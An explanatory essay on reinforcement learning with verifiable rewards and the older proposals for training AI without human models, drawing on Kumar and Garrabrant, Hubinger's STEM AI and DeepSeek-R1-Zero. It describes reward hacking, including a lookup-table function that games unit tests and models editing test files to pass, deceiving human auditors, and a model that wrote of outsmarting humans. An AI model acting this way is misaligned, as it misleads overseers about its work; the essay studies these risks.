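# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as a test of training AI without human models

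## What are verifiable rewards, and what is reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains language models by having a computer program score each answer. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, or run the model's code against a set of tests. An answer that passes receives a reward, and training makes similar answers more likely. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics, programming and science, where a program can often decide whether an answer is right. RLVR has produced much of the recent progress in "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer.

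Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) resembles an older idea in AI safety. In 2019 and 2020 a few researchers proposed building powerful systems that would learn mathematics, science or engineering and as little as possible about people, partly because such systems should be worse at deceiving anyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger, called his version STEM AI. They wanted to keep out human models, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict people's behaviour, approval, beliefs or mistakes. A model that earns its reward by passing a unit test does not have to please a human rater, so RLVR looks like a step towards that design. How close does it come to what they proposed? And what should we conclude about the proposal, given that models trained with RLVR still learn to exploit the programs that score them?

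### Pretraining and human feedback

Nearly every large language model begins with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on a huge body of text, most of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law, much like a scraped web page. It can produce the right name, but it continues the prompt as text instead of answering it as a question.

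Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They usually start by fine-tuning it on example questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply instead of rambling. To improve it further, they need a way to score its answers.

For several years the standard method was human feedback training, which OpenAI described in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any answer with a single number that predicts how good people would find it. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

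This suits requests that have no definite right answer. An explanation of opportunity cost, for example, should be clear and helpful, but nobody knows how to write a program that measures those qualities. But a reward model is a human model, since all it does is predict human approval. It also only approximates real approval, so if training optimises the score hard enough, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model.

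### A program in place of the reward model

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the objective of human feedback training, including the drift penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10, which they did not tune further) and zero otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 prompts consisted of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count.

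The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smallest model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the program's verdict, results got noisier, and training on the verdict alone worked better on the word problems.

Before the method had its current name, several groups had trained language models on the correctness of their answers, starting in 2022, and others had used feedback from running code. Lambert recalls that his team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name also covers tasks such as programming, where a test can confirm many different correct programs without a stored reference answer.

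*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous by applying it on a much larger scale and, in one version of the model, directly to a base model. By October 2026, most open reasoning models relied on the method, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). Closed developers publish less about their training. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, though the article doesn't specify how much of the reward comes from programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

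Verifiable rewards are appealing partly because a program is cheap to run and needs no annotators. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, gives another reason. A program could unambiguously check responses to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data, so the developers didn't have to train a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the learning signal.

### One training step

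The program that checks an answer returns a single number, often 1 or 0, which a training algorithm uses to update the model. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and used for R1. GRPO compares several answers to the same question with one another.

Suppose the question is a mathematics problem. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated attempts come out differently. Sample eight answers and run the checker, meaning the program that gives the reward, on each. Two pass and get 1; six fail and get 0. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

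$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. So each passing answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation instead, 0.463 here, which shrinks both figures slightly.)

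GRPO then updates the model. For each answer, it divides the probability under the adjusted model by the probability when the answer was produced, and multiplies this ratio by the answer's advantage. Training adjusts the model to increase the average of these products, which raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. A cap on the ratio, often around 20% in either direction, removes the incentive to move the model too far in one step. The standard version also keeps the drift penalty from human feedback training, although Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it as training runs grew longer and the rewards became less prone to over-optimisation. The cycle then repeats with new samples, often on questions the model has already seen.

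The size of the push depends on how unusual a pass is within its group.

| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0 (no update) |

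When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question because there is no difference to compare. Many developers therefore filter the problems before training, keeping those that the starting model solves perhaps 20% to 80% of the time. When only one answer to a hard question passes, training reinforces that answer most strongly, which is useful if the success is genuine.

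In the usual setup, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistaken step in a passing answer as much as the step that solved the problem. This is outcome feedback, which scores only the final result. Process feedback also scores the intermediate steps, but a program that judges steps is much harder to write than one that checks the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a correctness reward that depended only on the final answer and placed no constraint on the reasoning.

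### Common checkers

The simplest checker is an answer matcher. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the model writes out its working and puts 77 in a marked box at the end. The checker uses a short text search to extract the boxed answer, then compares it with the stored one. Most problems arise in the comparison. If the stored answer is "1/2", a matcher that compares text will reject "0.5", even though the two are equal. Such errors deny reward to correct answers but do not reward wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the stored answer.

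For code, the usual checker is a suite of unit tests, small programs that call the model's function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so they can miss faults. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

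Proof checkers are the strictest of the three. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the rules. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but the kernel cannot confirm that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that found vacuous statements, which are trivial to prove.

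A checker is exact if it accepts an answer if and only if the answer meets the intended goal, and partial otherwise. Researchers disagree about how common exact checkers are. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) treat the checkers in mathematics and code as exact and those nearly everywhere else as partial. For mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, this is nearly right if we consider only wrongly accepted answers. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct. For code, the HumanEval result is evidence against the claim. Even in mathematics, the claim holds only if the goal is the right number rather than sound reasoning.

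Many papers call all of these programs verifiers, and some extend the term to language models that judge answers. These judges learned what a good answer looks like from human text, so using one brings a human model back into the reward.

### Reward hacking

A partial checker leaves room for answers that pass without doing what the task intended. Each such answer is a false positive. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward by means that do not achieve the intended goal, and false positives are how a model does it under RLVR. The three Fibonacci tests already leave enough room. This function passes all of them:

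```python
def fib(n):
    return {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}.get(n, 0)
```

The function looks up the values that the tests expect in a table and returns 0 for everything else, without computing any Fibonacci numbers. For example, `fib(2)` returns 0 when it should return 1.

If the eight answers in the training step above include one honest solution, this lookup table and six failures, the honest solution and the lookup table both get an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes both more likely. If the problem is so hard that only the lookup table passes, it gets +2.65. Nothing in the reward discourages lookup tables, but whether the model comes to rely on them depends on how often it produces them and what else passes.

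To detect hard-coding, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a monitoring model in *Countdown-Code* to flag solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values chosen to pass them. In their main experiments, models could cheat more directly. The model had to build an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, but it could also edit the file containing the test so that the test returned "true" whatever the expression was. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when it passes the test but fails the original problem. This definition doesn't depend on intent, so a model can hack its reward without understanding that it is cheating.

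Arunkumar and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, requiring that the trained reward rise while performance on the true objective falls. A model might hard-code its answers to some problems and still get better at the rest, which is reward hacking under the first definition but perhaps not under the second. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether a model has learned to exploit its checker, because it counts the behaviour even when the model improves elsewhere.

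Developers turned to checkers partly to avoid reward hacking. DeepSeek said it kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because models hacked them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi dispute many researchers' assumption that a program would be hard to game, and point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

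## Why was training without human models thought safer?

The researchers who first wanted to keep human models out of AI mainly feared that a powerful system would fool the people who inspect it, not that it would hack its reward.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case at length in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Nearly every practical safety proposal of the time relied on human models. In "debate", for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to keep working on such methods while also developing alternatives.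 They noted that some of the existing work might carry over if the feedback came from "a purely algorithmic, independent system" instead of a person, a description that fits a checker.

A similar idea appeared earlier in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). The article describes an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but models minds only in ways its designers have approved.

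### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about a system that designs the transport network for a new city. Before building anything, the planners test the system on data from a fake city, then on stranger data to see whether it still works. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments, and the planners must decide whether to go ahead.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a transport plan after reading about it. The two mostly agree, but a plan can win approval and still be bad. They think the risk of a system finding such plans depends on whether it models people. A system that has learned what planners approve of may find them easily, while one that knows about transport but nothing about planners has no particular way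 of finding them.

Suppose a system produces 100 designs, 20 of them good, and all the good ones look good to the planners. If the system knows only about transport, a few of the 80 bad designs, say 4, will also look good by accident. Then 20 of the 24 designs that pass inspection are good, or 83%. If the system has also learned what planners overlook, it might make 40 of the bad designs look good, even though the planners inspect them just as carefully. Then only 20 of the 60 designs that pass are good, or 33%. Kumar and Garrabrant give no figures, and these only illustrate the direction of the effect.

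Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, a check by a judge whose standards the system has not learned to satisfy. They compare this to an exam: the more a student practises on past papers instead of studying the subject, the more a high mark reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, makes the same point. It says human approval can serve as a "test set", like the data that developers hold back from training to check what a model has learned, but stops working once the system has optimised for approval.

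Even without human models, the audit is not perfectly independent. If the planners reject a strange design, the engineers will change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may produce a version whose faults the planners cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself optimises for approval, because it happens less often. Engineers might debug a system a few dozen times, whereas human feedback training pushes a model towards predicted approval at every step.

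Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to the post. He agreed that losing independent audits would increase the risk, but thought that getting the training method right mattered far more. He also argued that any system that does what people want must contain some information about their preferences, so an audit can never be wholly independent of the system. This second objection seems weaker than the first. A system could know that passengers dislike long waits without knowing that planners rarely check the night timetable, which is the kind of knowledge it would need to get a bad plan past them. The audit argument requires only that the system not know what mistakes its judges make, though ordinary human writing mixes information about those mistakes with information about preferences.

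### Bugs and other risks

The next argument assumes that developers have a sound theory of how to build a safe system but make a mistake in building it. They do not know in advance which mistake they will make, so they want every system that such a mistake could produce to be safe. Kumar and Garrabrant think the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information would fail in less terrible ways.

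A simple example is a sign error in the objective, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. If the objective concerns puzzles, the system fails at puzzles, but if it represents what people value, the system might pursue the opposite of what they value.

This has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a bug that reversed the reward while a model was training on human ratings. A reversed reward would usually have led to gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, a result the researchers called "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed only when it had finished.

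The episode supports the claim that a reversed objective does more harm when it encodes human preferences. But it also fits Shah's reply that he did not expect developers to install a fixed objective they could never correct; OpenAI's researchers could fix the bug and train again.

Shah accepted the argument about manipulation. A system that can predict people's mistakes can more easily break into secure computers, hide its activity or talk its operators into something. Kumar and Garrabrant go further and call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people might produce one that manipulates them. One reader objected that a police analyst could train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that it was close to planning the perfect crime. That seems right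 for simple models. The argument applies only to a system that can already plan and act, and lacks only knowledge of people.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about threats. If a system cares about what people value, an outsider could win concessions from it by threatening to harm those things. Shah found this concern hard to reconcile with the goal of alignment, because only a system that shares human values is open to such threats, and he would still prefer to have that system.

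Two further arguments are more speculative. One is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. Shah answered that this matters mostly if alignment fails, because a civilisation that had solved alignment would stop it fairly quickly. The other is that, because people have goals and make plans, a system that predicts them well might come to contain parts with goals and plans of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling added only a little to this risk, and Shah agreed that it was small.

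### Difficulties with the proposal

Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive, and described four reasons why avoiding human models would be hard.

One problem with training AI without human models is that the resulting systems may not be useful enough. If somebody built a superb theorem prover, or a system that could manufacture objects atom by atom, giving people access to it would not obviously lead to a future they would like. Somebody would also have to turn useful tasks into precise ones that make no reference to people, without help from a system that understands people.

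Human models can also enter through the tasks. For example, it is hard to state a transport network problem without describing the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers.

Explicit objectives are also fragile, because people forget to write down things they care about. This was one reason researchers had moved towards looser instructions, which a machine needs a human model to interpret.

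Lastly, the most effective way to automate a human skill may be to model how people think, and their preferences may be hard to separate from the rest of their thinking.

Shah used information theory to argue that any restriction strong enough to keep human models out of a system also limits its usefulness. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of possible behaviors, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand and twenty leave about one in a million. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that acquire and correctly interpret the most bits, but a system with that much information about what people want understands people very well.

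He also doubted that many developers would accept such a limit. Competitors who ignored it would build more useful systems, so the proposal would help only if the world coordinated or one developer got far enough ahead to stop everyone else. In the second case, the AI would have to help its developers take control of events without predicting how society would respond.

Paul Christiano, who developed one of the main approaches based on human feedback, had made a similar objection to the earlier version of the idea. He replied on Arbital that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much capability for safety, and he doubted that they would gain much by it. He argued that if developers can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with their method of control, and the fault will probably cause other problems.

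Verifiable rewards have partly weakened the objection about competition. Developers adopted checkers because they worked well, and did so without sacrificing performance. But they still pretrained their models on human text, so this is only weak evidence about how much performance they would lose by adopting the whole proposal.

Kumar and Garrabrant ended by listing research they thought the proposal still needed, including ways to measure unwanted side effects, contain a system securely and prevent "specification gaming", an older term that covers most of what researchers now call reward hacking. They claimed that a system without human models would be worse at deceiving the people who check its work, not that it would be free of reward hacking. A model that hard-codes the answers to its unit tests therefore does not refute them, and their claim about deception needs separate evidence.

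They also thought developers should decide early whether to model people, because it should be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. It is therefore unclear how useful a partial approach would be.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), also at MIRI, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to examine the model's internal computations and make sure these dealt only with such problems. Hubinger expected the model to be much less able to trick people. He assessed all 11 proposals on four criteria.

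A training objective is outer aligned if we would like the result of a model pursuing it as well as possible. Hubinger thinks the objective for STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. More resources and less interference tend to help a system solve any problem, so the best possible problem solver would have reasons to act against people.

Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. STEM AI is unusual in this respect because its safety depends on the model not becoming an ideal problem solver. The hope is that a model that never thinks about anything outside its problems will never find reasons to act against people. But Hubinger points out that a model could think only about its assigned problems and still build a second model that thinks about the outside world.

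He suggests two ways to close it, though he does not say that either would work. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or they could permit only "myopic" searches, which compare an output with a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. He expects both to be easier without human models, partly because modelling an agent, such as a person, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

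A method is training-competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. Hubinger left open whether training without human models meets this standard, because the answer depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. In 2020 he could cite significant progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he didn't know how far it would go.

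Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger considers this perhaps one of the biggest obstacles, since a system confined to science cannot do most jobs. But STEM AI might be enough if people mainly want cures for diseases and new technology. It might be more profitable than any other form of advanced AI, and the profits could give its developers enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

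STEM AI could not help with that alignment work, because its safety depends on not modelling people, and aligning an AI with people requires modelling them. It is the only one of the eleven proposals with this limitation. It might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as simulating a whole human brain, but is unsure whether this would be possible or useful.

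### The 2021 conversation

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal at length with Shah, by then at DeepMind. Garrabrant said that his strongest reason for it, which concerned what an overseer can detect inside a model, was missing from the 2019 post.

Honest and manipulative thinking about people are similar, because explaining something well and deceiving someone both require predicting what the listener will understand and believe. Thinking about physics is different from both. Garrabrant guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a very capable model thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model thinking about people to help them from one trying to manipulate them.

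An overseer with this ability would only need to draw a line with all dangerous reasoning on one side and enough useful reasoning on the other, not separate all good reasoning from all bad. All thinking about people would be forbidden, even the harmless kind, and any sign of it would be a reason to stop the system. The proposal therefore depends on inspection, and a system that merely happened to know little about people would not meet Garrabrant's standard unless somebody could check. Shah was more optimistic about overseeing models that think about people, but agreed that it would be harder.

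They disagreed more about where human models come from. Shah thought that systems model humans to varying degrees, and that the degree depends mainly on a system's task and much less on the source of its feedback. A system trained to design transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if people grade its designs. A system that does sales or marketing will learn about customers no matter how its developers score it.

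Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Several leading safety proposals ask people to judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. Results in physics can be nearly independent of people, so feedback on conclusions need not contain much information about people. But nobody has a way to judge reasoning without relying on human habits and assumptions, so feedback on reasoning contains a good deal. Shah estimated that adding this feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, a figure he admitted to making up, while for sales or marketing it might add 1%. He said he had not appreciated the point before the conversation.

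Shah also observed that developers could remove process feedback from a method like debate and replace the human judge with an automated reward for results. He thought this would look like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. RLVR in its usual form also rewards results automatically.

Outcome feedback is also dangerous, because if nobody guides how a system reasons, training must find a way to reason by trial and error. Garrabrant compared this to running evolution. The resulting reasoning may be alien and hard for people to follow. Developers would therefore have to choose between a system whose reasoning they did not shape and one whose thoughts about people they cannot tell apart from manipulation. Garrabrant was not sure which was worse. He wanted research on both because their risks were so different, and because far fewer people were working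 on the first kind of system.

Whether this approach is safer also depends on how capable the system is. Shah mostly accepted that STEM AI would be safer for a system somewhat smarter than people, because it could not betray them successfully without modelling them. For far more capable systems, he found STEM AI much more frightening than the alternatives. If such a system had goals, more resources would help it achieve them, so it would have a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn against them. With human feedback, developers could at least hope to have taught the system to help people before it became so capable. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He only ever wanted to use the design for long enough to reach some technology that would make the rest of the problem easier.

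Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought the proposal was likely to succeed. Garrabrant's case required that a system could do advanced science without human models, that this would be safer, and that such a system would be powerful enough to make a decisive difference. He thought the combination was probable enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each part, and thought the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He expected learning general reasoning from people to usually be much easier than discovering it from scratch.

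### Conditions for training without human models

Kumar, Garrabrant and Hubinger's arguments imply a test for whether a training regime follows their proposal, though they never wrote one down. Most of the test's conditions are matters of degree, and a regime can meet some but not others. Verifiable rewards are most relevant to the third condition.

1. The training data contain little information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a virtual environment that a program generates, as opposed to human text and video.
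2. The tasks have precise goals that do not depend on what people think, and they reveal little about whoever set them.
3. The feedback does not come from people or from a model of their judgement, and it scores results instead of reasoning.
4. Developers can inspect the model and confirm that it is not thinking about people. For Hubinger, they must also make sure that it does not create other models that do.
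5. The people who audit the system's work keep their judgements out of its training, and the developers do not keep revising the system until its work passes the audit.
6. The system stays within its domain when people use it, and is not so capable that it could quickly learn about people on its own.

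## How much about people does a model trained on verifiable rewards still know?

A model trained on verifiable rewards has roughly as much knowledge of people as its base model had. The checker's verdicts add very little to that knowledge, but developers do nothing to remove it, and other stages of training usually add more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, is the best test case because DeepSeek left out the demonstrations and preference training that most models go through.

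### Pretraining

DeepSeek pretrained R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as plain web pages and e-books. To predict the next word of a novel, an advertisement or an argument in a comment section, a network has to learn something about what people want, believe and get wrong. The proposal's first condition, that the training data contain little information about people, therefore fails before reinforcement learning begins.

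Some of the web pages also contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek says its base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. OpenAI trained its chat models on human ratings, so the base model probably saw many examples of the kind of answer raters like. This means a model can pick up some of the results of human feedback from the web even when its developer leaves that feedback out of training.

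R1-Zero's test scores suggest that it still had this knowledge after reinforcement learning. It scored 88.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions whose 57 subjects include psychology, sociology and marketing, compared with 90.8% for the full R1. It scored 93.1% on CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, where the right answer often depends on what the people in the sentence would plausibly do. Neither test measures how well a model predicts a reviewer's mistakes, but a model that knew only science would do badly on much of both.

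### Problems and tests

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled answers per question. It gave the model a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a user's question before answering it, but no worked examples. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

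People wrote most of the problems. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A geometry problem contains little information about people beyond what its setter found interesting. Multiple-choice questions probably contain slightly more, because setters tend to pick wrong options that will tempt students. The 8,000 bug-fixing tasks contain more still, because DeepSeek took them from real fault reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model had to work out what the person reporting the fault wanted.

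The tests also reflect human mistakes. For 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It threw out any test that correct submissions failed, then selected tests that exposed errors in past contestants' incorrect submissions. But the model being trained receives only a score from these tests, which can convey very little about those errors.

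### The information in a verdict

A verdict carries less information the easier it is to predict. If a model passes with probability *p*, the average information in a pass or fail, measured in bits, is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose the model passes 10% of its episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a problem. A pass carries log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, because it is unlikely, while a failure carries only 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per episode. The pass/fail results of a million episodes therefore carry at most about 469,000 bits, which is 59 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text. That maximum rises to 125 kilobytes at a 50% pass rate, the most informative rate, and falls to about 10 kilobytes at 1%.

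R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps of 512 answers each). Judging each answer correct or incorrect provided at most one bit, or 0.67 megabytes in total, and a pass-or-fail score for format could at most have doubled that. If we count only one bit per token, the pretraining text provided 1.85 terabytes, more than a million times as much.

This bound shows that a model could not build a detailed picture of human psychology from verdicts alone. However much the writers of an answer key know about people, very little of that knowledge can reach the model through the reward. GRPO's calculations cannot add more, because processing a signal never increases the information it contains.

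But the same bound applies to human raters, since a person who picks the better of two answers also supplies at most one bit. The rater's bit reflects human approval, while the checker's reflects correctness. Developers also usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so its scores draw on what that model learned about people from text, as well as on the raters' choices.

The bound also leaves out the problems themselves, which the model processes in full, and it doesn't limit how much a model can improve. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, explain why. If a mathematics question has a single right answer, the question already determines it, so in Shannon's sense training has no information about the answer left to add:

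$$H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

Here *X* is the question and *Y* is the answer. Training can make the answer easier for the model to compute. A few bits can make a big difference if they select a method the model could already carry out.

A low bound also doesn't protect against reward hacking, because most exploits are short. A few dozen bytes are enough to state that the tests only try 0, 1 and 10, or that the reviewers never check the night timetable. A model could learn thousands of facts like the first from verdicts, but it could learn facts like the second only if the reward depended on what reviewers overlook.

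### Demonstrations and preferences

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. DeepSeek therefore built the full R1 in several stages, and most of the additions taught it more about people.

The first was a set of several thousand worked examples. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek preferred "I" because users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles a person's train of thought. The company acknowledged that this might also lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1's reasoning style therefore partly reflects what its developers knew about readers.

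After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. These examples gave the model explicit practice in modelling people, because DeepSeek's guidelines asked for the reasoning in them to begin by analysing who the users are, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not stated.

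The last stage combined checkers with two reward models. The first predicted which answers were more helpful, and DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged those pairs, so the preferences imitated human ones. The second predicted whether an answer was safe, and was trained on 106,000 labelled examples. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

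During this stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. R1-Zero had scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 despite its high marks on MMLU and CLUEWSC, so a model can evidently have a good deal of knowledge about people without being trained to write responses they prefer.

For Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument, R1-Zero's main advantage is that nobody had trained it to satisfy a reviewer, so a reviewer's approval of its work should be better evidence than approval of R1's. But the network already contained the knowledge it would need to win approval dishonestly, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out, and a prompt or further training might bring that knowledge into use.

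R1-Zero is also unusual in going straight from pretraining to verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, the openly documented pipeline that gave RLVR its name, trains first on demonstrations, then on preference comparisons, and only then on verifiable rewards, so the model has already learned what people prefer before the checker scores any of its answers.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written problems too. In *Absolute Zero*, they trained a single model both to invent coding tasks and to solve them. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Running the code in Python gives the correct result, so nobody has to write an answer key. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged,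 and they say the model could have started without it.

The model is rewarded for solving tasks correctly and for proposing tasks that are difficult but possible. If it solves a proposed task on a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − *s*, or nothing if *s* is 0. A task solved one time in four therefore gives a reward of 0.75. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family this way raised its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

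Absolute Zero comes closer than R1-Zero to meeting the proposal's second condition, that tasks have precise goals and reveal little about their setters. It comes no closer to meeting the first, because it still starts with a model pretrained on human text. Training also gives the proposer an incentive to predict which tasks will be hard for the solver. The solver is the same model rather than a person, but it may find similar things hard because it learned from human writing.

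A model trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the influence of human text in an alarming way. At step 132, while planning a new task, it wrote that the task should be "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such training still needed oversight.

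The passage is weaker evidence of a hostile goal than it looks, because the researchers' own instructions told the model to write a problem for a "test subject" and described it as "meant to be an I.Q. test". A model pretrained on the web could easily turn that into a boast about outwitting people. The researchers do not report that it acted on the idea. Still, it was thinking about beating people during a task that was only about code. Garrabrant's rule treats any sign of thinking about people as a reason to stop the system, so under that rule the run should have ended there.

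### Gains from random rewards

Training on verdicts can improve a model a lot even though a verdict carries less than one bit, possibly because the ability is mostly present after pretraining and reinforcement learning only brings it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) produced the most striking evidence for this in *Spurious Rewards* by removing the information altogether.

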